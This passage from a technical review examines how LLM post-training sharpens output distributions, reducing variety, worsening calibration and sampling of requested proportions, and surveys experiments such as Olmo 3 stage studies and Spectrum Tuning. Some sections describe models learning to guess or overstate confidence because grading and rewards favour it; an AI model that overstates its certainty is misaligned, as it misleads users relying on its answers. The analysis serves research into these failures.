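| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports an independent check on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible ones when simply asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. On such questions, most of the improvement seems to come from asking for many answers at once.

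The prompting results show that the narrowed models could still produce the missing answers, much as the model in Huang and colleagues' travel experiment could list destinations it never named when asked for only one. The results don't show that raters' preferences caused the narrowing, because a model that had learned to repeat itself from repetitive fine-tuning examples could respond to the same prompts in the same way.

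### One power, three failures

Raising a model's probabilities to a power above 1 affects confidence, variety and requested proportions together, whatever the cause. Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and post-training cubes them. Dividing the cubes (0.216, 0.027 and 0.001) by their sum, 0.244, gives new probabilities of 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%.

If this is a factual question and the base model was well calibrated on questions of this kind, its most likely answer is right 60% of the time. Sharpening doesn't change which answer is most likely, so that answer is still right 60% of the time, but its probability is now about 28 points too high. If the three answers are equally acceptable cities, the effective number of answers falls from 2.45 to 1.45. If a user asked for a 60/30/10 split, the total variation distance from the target is 0.29. Before rounding,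 this equals the error in confidence, because both measure the probability that moved from the other two answers to the most likely one.

The power needn't be 3. With a typicality bias of α = 0.1 on whole answers, it depends on β as follows.

| β | Power γ | Probabilities of the three answers | Confidence minus accuracy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0 points | 2.45 |
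| 0.1 | 2 | 78.3% / 19.6% / 2.2% | 18.3 points | 1.81 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 88.5% / 11.1% / 0.4% | 28.5 points | 1.45 |
| 0.025 | 5 | 97.0% / 3.0% / 0.01% | 37.0 points | 1.15 |

Developers are unlikely to avoid sharpening, because it can also raise accuracy. If the three factual answers are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a reply drawn from the base model is right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). After cubing, this rises to 56%, because the model gives its best guess more often. A benchmark that scores one reply per question would record this as an improvement.

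Sharpening may be a large part of what post-training does to a distribution, but it isn't all of it. Post-training changed how answers ranked by probability in Gu and colleagues' experiment with random digits and in Binz and colleagues' comparison of models with people, and sharpening can't change that ranking.

### Why stated confidence and self-assessment need something more

A model's stated confidence, like a self-assessment, has its own probability distribution, separate from the distribution over answers. Raising the probability of "Paris" from 60% to 88.5% therefore does not change a written "60%" to "88.5%". Sharpening the distribution over written figures makes the most common figure more common, which improves stated confidence if that figure is correct.

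A model with a narrow output distribution can still communicate its uncertainty well. If it is 80% sure that a claim is true, answering "probably" every time is more useful than answering "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. A method that measures confidence by counting repeated answers would rate this model as certain, even though "probably" expresses the right amount of doubt.

The same reward formula can still produce overstatement if the reward favours confident wording. Suppose "I'm certain" and "I think so" start out equally likely, and raters give "I'm certain" 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.05, the model will use it 88% of the time. The cause here is the raters' preference for confidence rather than for familiar text, so correcting one of these biases in the reward would leave the other in place.

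Self-assessment raises the same difficulty. A reward for agreeing to help would make a model accept more tasks, including ones it will fail. To predict its failures, a model also needs information about its own abilities, which neither sharpening nor a reward for agreeing provides.

### Does the reward objective itself cause collapse?

The formula for q\* assumes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some training has no such penalty, and Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing the average reward causes collapse by itself. They analyse a model that chooses directly among a few answers and improves by small, exact steps. The ratio of any two answers then changes according to

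d/dt ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) = qᵢaᵢ − qⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the reward for answer i minus the current average reward. The factor qᵢ is there because a model learns from an answer only when it produces it. A common answer therefore gets more reinforcement than an equally good but rarer one, which makes it more common still.

For example, a model might give two right answers probabilities of 50% and 30% and a wrong answer 20%, with a reward of 1 for either right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Solving the equation numerically shows that when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the right answers are at about 78% and 21%. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling would have left them at 62.5% and 37.5%, the same ratio as before.

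If every answer earns the same reward, each aᵢ is zero and nothing changes, so Sinha and colleagues' description of the collapse as inevitable, even with equal rewards, needs qualification. In the example, the pressure comes from the wrong answer and weakens as that answer disappears, so collapse continues ever more slowly. Sinha and colleagues also claim that the result holds with or without a penalty in training, but a penalty changes the objective. The optimum of the penalized objective, derived earlier, preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers.

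*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a penalty prevents collapse. Its proof shows that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. But that probability could be as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and no user would ever see such an answer. Neither proof shows how much variety survives in practice.

A developer can preserve more variety by increasing β, but this weakens all of the reward's effects. With a typicality bias of 0.1, raising β from 0.05 to 1 reduces the power from 3 to 1.1, which almost eliminates sharpening. But if a good answer and a bad one start out equally likely and the good one is worth one point more, its probability rises to only 73%, whereas with β at 0.05 it would be practically certain.

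Changing the reward is more precise. If t(y) is the distribution the developer wants, the reward

R(y) = β ln[t(y) / p(y)]

makes the optimum exactly t. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this reward to recover a target with two separate peaks. For four cities at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, an even split with β at 0.05 requires rewards of about −0.024, −0.009, 0.011 and 0.046. These are small adjustments, but they require knowing the starting probabilities and the desired ones.

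Several proposed methods approximate this correction. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that the optimum spreads probability evenly over all good answers. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer occurs. *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards answers that the model gives less often than in a known target distribution, and it estimates the model's current distribution by counting its answers. Collapse therefore results from the rewards and penalties that developers choose, and reinforcement learning doesn't require it.

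### Questions the model has not solved

Typicality bias explains sharpening among equally good answers, but the answers to a factual question are not equally good. Rewarding the right answer can make the model confident only where it is right on the training questions. On a new question, though, the model can rely only on what it already knows and on habits it learned from other questions, and one of those habits may be to commit to a single answer.

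The formula for q\* shows why rewarding accuracy would teach this habit. Suppose a model has three possible answers to each of a large set of questions and can't tell which is right, but the first is right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. Each answer's average reward is then its chance of being right. With β at 0.25, the optimum gives the three answers probabilities of 85%, 13% and 2%. With β at 0.05, the first answer gets 99.9%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. The model has learned to give its best guess almost every time without learning any new facts. This can happen even if no rater prefers familiar text.

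The habit is a disadvantage when a user can make many attempts. Suppose a base model gives two wrong answers 60% and 38% of the time and the right one 2% of the time. It has an 87% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 100 tries. Cubing the three probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers that chance to 0.3%. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar pattern, in which base models overtook models trained on verifiable rewards when both made many attempts.

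Their own study of Olmo 3 contains a milder example. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the version trained to reason at length solved 87.7% on one attempt and the version trained to answer directly solved 81.2%. When one success in 16 attempts was enough, the reasoning version solved 95.7% and the direct version 98.2%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer generated by always choosing the likeliest token. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models converging on the misconception. But this happened with all the models they tested, so it isn't evidence that post-training was the cause.

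### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can also become overconfident without losing any variety in its answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A method that compares repeated answers would detect this uncertainty, but the model failed by answering when it didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pre-training. No pattern connects most people with their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. They prove that if a base model is calibrated in a limited sense, its error rate on such questions will be at least roughly the share of these facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

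Post-training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" to these questions, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know".

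A reward with the same rule would almost eliminate abstention. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to guess and to say that it doesn't know, and its guesses are right 30% of the time. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.3, and abstaining gets 0. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy is to guess 99.8% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. This is the same rule as for accepting a task, L / (G + L), with a gain G of 1 and the penalty as the loss L. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 90% requires 9. At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.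 An examiner can vary the threshold and check whether the model abstains on the right questions, without asking it to state its confidence as a number.

This argument fits self-assessment better than sharpening does, because deciding whether to answer resembles deciding whether to accept a task. It explains why a model might attempt everything, but not why it would write "95%" after an answer that is right 60% of the time, since a test that grades only the answer gives the same score whatever number follows. Such grading removes any reason to state the right number, but the preference for a high one has to come from elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues also only analyzed incentives, and did not train models under different grading rules to measure the effect.

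### Narrow training data

The stage study of Olmo 3 is the best evidence that some of the loss of variety comes from data rather than rewards. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, with 16 replies to each prompt. The Think versions learned to reason at length, and the Instruct versions learned to answer directly. The RL-Zero versions went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without example answers, preference pairs or a KL penalty. The table gives the average change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety of meaning.

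| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

Think's fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned copy of Think, which had already lost most of its output variety, and then trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round restored a median of 40% of the variety lost in the first. Fine-tuning with the same cross-entropy loss thus reduced variety on one dataset and increased it on another, as expected if fine-tuning makes a model match its examples.

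When Think answered without its written reasoning, its accuracy fell by 18 points on grade-school mathematics and 32 on HumanEval, but its answers stayed about as similar to one another in meaning as before. The narrowing therefore doesn't depend on the model reasoning before it answers.

The RL-Zero results are evidence against the idea that maximizing reward soon destroys variety. However, these versions improved much less than Think. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a language model judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's. They may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little. The type of reward also mattered, since versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

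Some of the variety was lost because the post-trained models made fewer mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all the replies with that of the correct ones. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct replies, so most of it was real narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another, HumanEval. In creative writing, where no answer is incorrect, the post-trained models lost 63% of the base model's variety but won more than 97% of comparisons with it.

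These comparisons are observational. The Think and Instruct data differ in source, format and subject, so we can't tell which property mattered. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1, so the lower temperature probably made it look less varied than it is. Think and Instruct ended with almost the same variety despite their different data, so data may determine when variety disappears more than how much remains.

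Narrow training data can also reduce variety without making a model overconfident, whereas sharpening would do both. A model that learns from two teachers may adopt their usual plots and phrases without becoming more certain about facts. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the one with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. Tülu 3 and the Think version of Olmo 3, however, lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning. The models and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that variety and confidence calibration may deteriorate at different stages.

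## How can a common cause be tested, and do the failures appear together?

The evidence that variety and confidence calibration deteriorate at different stages of post-training comes from different models doing different tasks. A sound test would measure all four failures on one model at every stage of its training. Nobody appears to have published one, but several studies measure two of the failures together, and separate experiments on the same three pairs of models cover three of the four.

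### One model, four measurements

Olmo 3 is a good choice for a joint test because Karouzos and colleagues have already measured variety and accuracy from its base model to its finished versions, with written reasoning on and off. They did not measure confidence. They also checked whether the test questions appeared in the post-training data by looking for shared 13-token sequences. Nine of their 15 tests overlapped with the data by 2% or less, and the other six by 7% to 30%. A joint test needs the same check, because memorizing an answer can raise accuracy and confidence and reduce variety together.

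The four measurements should use the same questions where possible, so that the scores can't differ just because one test covered a harder subject. Suppose the request is for a prime number between 1,000 and 1,100, of which there are 16. The experimenter first asks the model whether it will succeed, with reasoning turned off so that it can't work out the answer first. The experimenter then collects independent replies and counts how many are valid and how many different primes they contain. The experimenter can also ask how likely a particular reply is to be right, such as 1,057, which is not prime because it equals 7 × 151. Finally, the model is asked to name 1,009 half the time and to divide the other half equally among the remaining 15 primes.

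Temperature should stay at 1, with no cutoff on unlikely tokens, so that the replies reflect the model's own probabilities. Prompt wording also has to stay the same across versions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes much of instruction-tuned models' miscalibration to how they judge their own answers, so every version should be given the answer in the same way. Running the post-trained versions with and without their chat format separates the effect of the format from that of training.

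*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends reporting expected calibration error (ECE), output entropy and abstention alongside accuracy, and giving every model the same number of attempts. Also measuring whether outputs are valid, whether they match requested proportions, and how accurate predictions of success are would complete the test for a common cause.

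These data allow a test for a single mechanism, which is to use one failure to predict the other. If a model's answers to factual questions imply that post-training cubed its probabilities, it should call heads 93% of the time for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If it instead calls heads 99% of the time, the exponent for the coin is about 5.4 rather than 3, and the two failures don't come from one uniform sharpening.

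### Scores that a perfect model would get

Suppose a perfect sampler draws 100 answers from ten equally likely options. It should produce each option ten times, but chance will give some options 7 draws and others 13. Its total variation distance from the target will average about 0.12, although nothing is wrong with it. For k equally likely options and n draws, the average is approximately

expected distance ≈ √[(k − 1) / (2πn)]

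as long as each option is expected several times. A thousand draws reduce it to 0.04 in this example. With 100 options and only 100 draws, an exact calculation gives 0.37. For targets with unequal probabilities, *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives a general upper bound, which is 0.158 for the ten-option case.

The simplest remedy is a simulated baseline. The experimenter simulates drawing the same number of answers from the target distribution, calculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. *PAWBench* (2026), which tests whether video generators show possible outcomes in the right proportions, includes an example. Eleven generators had an average distance of 0.312 from the correct distributions. Matched samples drawn from the correct distributions had an average distance below 0.092 in 99% of simulations, so chance can't explain the generators'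 result.

Sampling error also differs between models. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), estimates varied more for a condition with widely spread answers than for one with nearly all its answers on two outcomes. A base model's score is therefore noisier than a collapsed model's. Suppose the base model samples perfectly from ten options and the instruction-tuned model always gives the same answer. With 100 draws, the base model will score about 0.12 and the instruction-tuned model exactly 0.90, a difference of 0.78. The true difference is 0.90, so sampling error makes post-training look less damaging than it is.

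Small samples bias ECE upward too. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias grows as the true error shrinks. The bias also depends on how a model's confidence is distributed. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each answer 100 questions. One spreads its confidence evenly over ten bins and has an expected ECE of about 0.10. The other is 95% confident every time and has an expected ECE of about 0.02. If instruction tuning concentrates a model's confidence near 100%, it can lower measured ECE without improving calibration.

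*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the overestimate can differ between models and proposes subtracting an estimate of it. One can also simulate a baseline here by keeping the model's confidence scores, marking each answer right with the probability its score gives, and recalculating ECE many times. *V-ECE* (2026) instead measures how much a correction to the confidence scores helps on questions not used to fit it. A poor correction can only lower that estimate, so noise no longer makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

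### What a correlation across models can show

Testing many finished models is easier than following one through training, but correlations across models are harder to interpret. Suppose miscalibration and repetition have separate causes, but more capable models do better on both. If capability correlates at −0.7 with each failure and nothing else connects them, the two failures will correlate at 0.49.

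Ability can also hide a connection. In *ConfidenceBench*, larger models and more reasoning effort generally went with better calibration, whereas larger models were often less varied on NoveltyBench. If ability had a correlation of −0.7 with miscalibration and 0.7 with repetition, it would produce a correlation of −0.49 between them and could cancel the effect of a real common cause. Researchers can adjust for ability, z, with a partial correlation:

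r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

The adjustment is only as good as the measure of ability.

Mixing base and instruction-tuned models in one sample creates another false link, because everything that post-training changes will appear to vary together. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting each base model's scores from those of its instruction-tuned counterpart and correlating the changes. A correlation between the changes still doesn't isolate a mechanism, because a developer that post-trains more heavily may worsen several failures through unrelated parts of its data.

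Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 30 independent pairs of scores, or more if the scores are noisy. Thirty models would provide fewer than 30 independent pairs, because models resemble one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. When errors are that similar, averaging three forecasts removes about as much noise as averaging 1.2 independent ones. This finding concerns forecasts rather than the four failures, but models that learn from similar text or from one another's answers may well share other faults.

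### Three model pairs on three benchmarks

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of confidence and variety. It tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B. These models date from 2024, but their base versions are public. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA.

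For each question, the researchers took the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. In a second prompt, they showed the model that answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. The model also wrote five explanations of up to 100 tokens each, at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers measured the share of distinct word pairs in the five explanations, and how much each explanation's wording differed from the others (1 − Self-BLEU).

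Three model pairs on three benchmarks give nine comparisons. The table counts how many measures rose and fell after instruction tuning.

| Measure | Rose | Fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy over the answer options | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| ECE of answer likelihood | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average stated confidence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Variety across rationales (1 − Self-BLEU) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
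| Share of distinct word pairs | 3 | 6 | 0 |

In all nine comparisons, calibration of answer likelihood worsened and variety across rationales fell. ECE rose by as little as 0.5 points for Llama on ARC-Easy, which could be chance, and as much as 21.1 points for Mistral on MMLU. The nine results are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be, because they come from only three model pairs. If each pair's variety were equally likely to rise or fall on all its benchmarks together, it would fall in all three pairs one time in eight.

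The ECE of stated confidence usually improved after instruction tuning, which appears to contradict this pattern. The base models had mostly stated too little confidence, and instruction tuning raised it in every case, so whether ECE improved or worsened depended on where the base model started. On ARC-Easy, the base version of Llama stated an average confidence of 49.2% and got 82.2% right. After instruction tuning, its accuracy was the same and its stated confidence was 90.4%, so it went from 33 points too low to 8 points too high, and its ECE fell from 33.0 to 8.5. On MMLU, the same model went from 16 points too low to 23 points too high, and its ECE rose. Qwen's stated confidence rose on all three benchmarks but remained below its accuracy.

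Proskurina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that changes in variety are not consistently associated with changes in uncertainty or calibration. This is partly because they consider all the measures, including distinct word pairs and stated confidence, which improved in some comparisons and worsened in others. But even for the two measures that always worsened, the size of one change did not clearly predict the size of the other. Mistral's variety fell by 0.187 on ARC-Easy, the largest drop in the nine comparisons, but its likelihood ECE rose by only 1.8 points. Qwen's likelihood ECE rose by 16.9 points on MMLU, where its variety fell by only 0.043, one of the smallest drops. Across all nine, the correlation between the two changes is 0.16, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few comparisons.

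Results for individual questions also suggest that the two changes are largely unrelated. On ARC-Easy, Llama's answer entropy fell on 62.0% of questions, and the variety of its rationales fell on 71.7%. Both fell on 45.5% of questions, close to the roughly 44.5% expected if the changes were unrelated. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, variety fell on 73% of the questions where entropy fell and on 72% of those where it rose. In the researchers' counts for these rationales, a fall in both measures is the most common outcome mainly because each fall is common by itself.

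The same counts show that instruction tuning did more than sharpen Llama's answer probabilities. Sharpening can never increase entropy, but Llama's answer entropy rose on 38% of the ARC-Easy questions.

To test whether variety fell only because the models changed their answers or wrote longer rationales, the researchers kept only the CommonsenseQA questions where both versions of a model chose the same answer, and cut the rationales to matching lengths. This left between 904 and 1,104 of the 1,200 questions for each pair of versions. The drop in variety across rationales shrank from 0.080 to 0.036 for Qwen, from 0.088 to 0.069 for Mistral and from 0.041 to 0.012 for Llama. Answer choice and length seem to account for a good part of the original drop, but a statistically significant drop remained in all three models. The share of distinct word pairs hardly changed for Qwen and rose by about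 0.05 for the others.

Both measures of variety concern wording. In the published example, which asks why the smell of perfume spreads through a classroom, all ten rationales from the two versions of Mistral explain that the answer is diffusion. The instruction-tuned version phrases this more uniformly, but the base version gives no other explanation. The experiment is consistent with a single stage damaging both confidence and variety, but it provides little support for a single mechanism and little evidence about variety of meaning.

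### Requested proportions on the same models

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested distribution matching on the same three families. Each model made 200 separate choices for each of five stated distributions with two or five options. The average total variation distance from the stated distribution was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 with this many draws, so even the base models were poor samplers. On one target, a 70/30 choice, instruction tuning instead reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

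The next table combines the two studies. The first three rows average the changes that Proskurina and colleagues found on their three benchmarks.

| Change after instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of answer likelihood (points) | +10.8 | +11.0 | +3.2 |
| Variety across rationales | −0.073 | −0.151 | −0.060 |
| Average stated confidence (points) | +10.4 | +22.7 | +43.0 |
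| Distance from requested proportions | +0.34 | +0.26 | +0.15 |

Llama changed least on answer likelihood, variety and requested proportions, as expected if the three failures varied together. But with three models, the same model would change least on all three measures by chance one time in nine. Llama also had by far the largest rise in stated confidence. Whatever caused that rise apparently did not limit the damage to its other probabilities.

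Studies of OLMo 2 measured both failures after each training stage. In Jang and colleagues' test, the distance from the requested proportions rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The variety scores that Khoriaty and colleagues obtained for the 7B version also worsened at every stage. However, supervised fine-tuning caused about three-quarters of the loss of variety on general instructions but only about 40% of the rise in distance. Preference training caused another 44% of that rise but relatively little further loss of variety. The two failures therefore worsened at the same stages but not in proportion, though the studies used different prompts and formats.

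Jang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of additional training. Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of the Qwen base model pre-trained on trillions of extra tokens, had an average distance of 0.168, slightly better than the ordinary base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540, so more training alone doesn't explain its poorer sampling.

In another experiment, they added a fraction α of the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model:

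weights = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

With the prompt fixed, Qwen's distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25. The probability of its most common answer rose from 59% to 95% over that range. OLMo 2 showed the same trend. One could measure all four failures at each α to see whether they grow together. But α scales every part of the update at once, so even failures with unrelated causes might rise in parallel. Finding that one failure appeared at a small α and another only near the end of the range would be more informative, because it would count against a single mechanism.

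### Other pairs of failures

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured repetition and its effect on sampling-based confidence. On TruthfulQA, the base version of Qwen3 14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. When all ten answers agree, sampling-based confidence is always 100%, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.5. The model's token probabilities retained a little information, with an AUROC of 0.603. Lack of variety can therefore make one measure of confidence uninformative even if the two failures have no common cause.

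The amount of repetition varied with the training recipe. Liu found that all ten answers agreed on 4.0% of questions for Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B trained with direct preference optimization, but on only 0.5% for Tülu 3 8B. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors across the training stages of Tülu 3 8B and a Mistral lineage, and reports that preference training and reinforcement learning multiplied these errors by up to 13.7. If that pattern holds for Tülu, the model made more confident errors even though its ten answers rarely all agreed. But both studies define their failures by thresholds, so smaller losses of variety could go unnoticed.

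PAWBench includes a small test of proportions and variety in newer models. Five models that accept images predicted what would happen next in a scene, without being told the correct proportions. GPT-5.5's predictions were furthest from those proportions, with an average distance of 0.423, and covered the smallest share of possible outcomes, 34.3%. GLM-5V Turbo came closest to the correct proportions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash covered the most outcomes. Models with larger distances tended to have lower coverage (r = −0.45), but a correlation of that size is uninformative with only five models.

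A survey experiment by Jang and colleagues links the same two failures more closely. GPT-4o answered opinion questions in the role of people with specified ages, incomes and political parties. The researchers repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57% of them the answer never changed. The pooled answers had a distance of 0.46 from real survey results. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options between calls made the answers more varied and reduced that distance by 21%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because real opinions are spread over several options and a model that varies its answers will often move closer to them.

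Some evidence goes against a general loss of variety. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) compared the variety of model writing with that of human writing and found no significant difference between base models (mean score 0.274) and instruction-tuned models (0.305). The standard deviations were about 0.09, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The study tested whether models match human variety, and a base model can fail by being too varied.

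Joint studies omit failures of self-assessment more often than the other failures. The closest experiment, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three versions trained further on the same mathematics problems. One version learned from another model's correct solutions, one from rewards for right answers, and one from a teacher model's token-by-token corrections to its own attempts (on-policy distillation). The researchers measured how concentrated each model's token probabilities were before it began reasoning and after it finished.

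| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy by majority vote | Accuracy using the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the worst signal before reasoning and the most useful one afterwards, so the two abilities evidently don't have to improve or deteriorate together. However, an AUROC of 0.320 means the model's probabilities were more concentrated before problems it went on to fail, so reversing the score would give a fairly good predictor. The measure also reflects only how predictable the next token is, so a model that opens every solution with the same phrase would look confident about all of them. Asking the model whether it will succeed would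 test self-assessment more directly.

No study found so far measures all four failures on the same models. Moran and Whiting's study has the broadest evidence on self-assessment but didn't test variety or requested proportions. For the other three failures, the best evidence comes from combining two studies of three older model pairs, and neither study had the models predict their own success.

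## Does training that repairs one failure repair the others?

An experimenter can train one model to fix a single failure and measure its other failures before and after. Only the added training can then explain any changes. A correlation across finished models cannot isolate a cause this way, because the models differ in size, data, ability and post-training.

The size of the changes matters as well as their direction. Suppose post-training has cubed every probability and rescaled them, so that heads on a 70/30 coin and a trivia answer with a 70% chance of being right both move from 70% to 93%. Training that takes the cube root of every probability and rescales would return both to 70%. Suppose instead that post-training has moved heads to 99% but left the trivia answer at its correct 70%. The same cube-root training would then move heads to 82% and the trivia answer to 57%, partly repairing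 one failure and creating another, which counts against a single mechanism.

If training that repairs one failure also improves the others, they may share a cause, but the data may also have been broad enough to fix unrelated problems, or the new training may have overwritten old habits regardless of what it taught. Comparing the model with a second copy given the same amount of unrelated training helps rule out this last explanation. If the others do not improve, the failures may still share a cause, because the training may have taught only a narrow skill, such as turning a random string into a coin flip, and left that cause in place.

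### Spectrum Tuning

The broadest of these experiments is Spectrum Tuning. Sorensen and colleagues built its dataset, Spectrum Suite, from more than 40 sources and divided it into more than 90 tasks. Some tasks contain people's differing opinions or preferences. Others contain many interchangeable texts of one kind, such as poems in a given form. Still others contain draws from a random process or problems that require reasoning under uncertainty. Every task has a description and a set of outputs, and some pair each output with an input. In a survey task, for example, the inputs are questions and the outputs are one person's answers.

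Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several of the task's examples in shuffled order. The model predicts each output in turn, and the cross-entropy loss includes only the output tokens. In 20% of sequences the description is missing, and the loss then excludes the first output because the model has nothing to predict it from. The model trains once on each of about 38,800 sequences.

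For example, suppose a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely. Before any flips, the best prediction is 50% heads. After seven heads in ten flips, it is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67%. A model that predicts 99% heads is penalized heavily whenever tails comes up. The training therefore rewards a model for spreading its probability when it has seen few examples and narrowing it as examples accumulate.

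Sorensen and colleagues trained three base models this way and tested them on tasks from sources outside the training data. The table compares them with the original base models and the developers' instruction-tuned versions. The first measure is an average over five tasks, and the second is an average over seven. The third is the number of distinct valid answers in 100 tries when the prompt contains only a description.

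| Measure | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Gemma 3 12B | 0.083 | 0.263 | 0.066 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.075 | 0.273 | 0.073 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.068 |
| Distinct valid answers | Gemma 3 12B | Not given | 6.2 | 40.5 |
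| | Qwen3 14B | 10.1 | 4.9 | 32.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | Not given | 24.0 | 37.4 |
| | Average of the three | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |

The figure of 4.9 for instruction-tuned Qwen is calculated from the three-model average. Without examples in the prompt, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, which explains their low yield. After Spectrum Tuning, more than 60% were valid, and about half of the valid ones were distinct. Some of this improvement carried over to ordinary chat requests. On NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts, the retrained Gemma had a higher yield, as judged by human raters, than either the base or the instruction-tuned version. On another set of 100 open-ended prompts, it did about as well as the base model.

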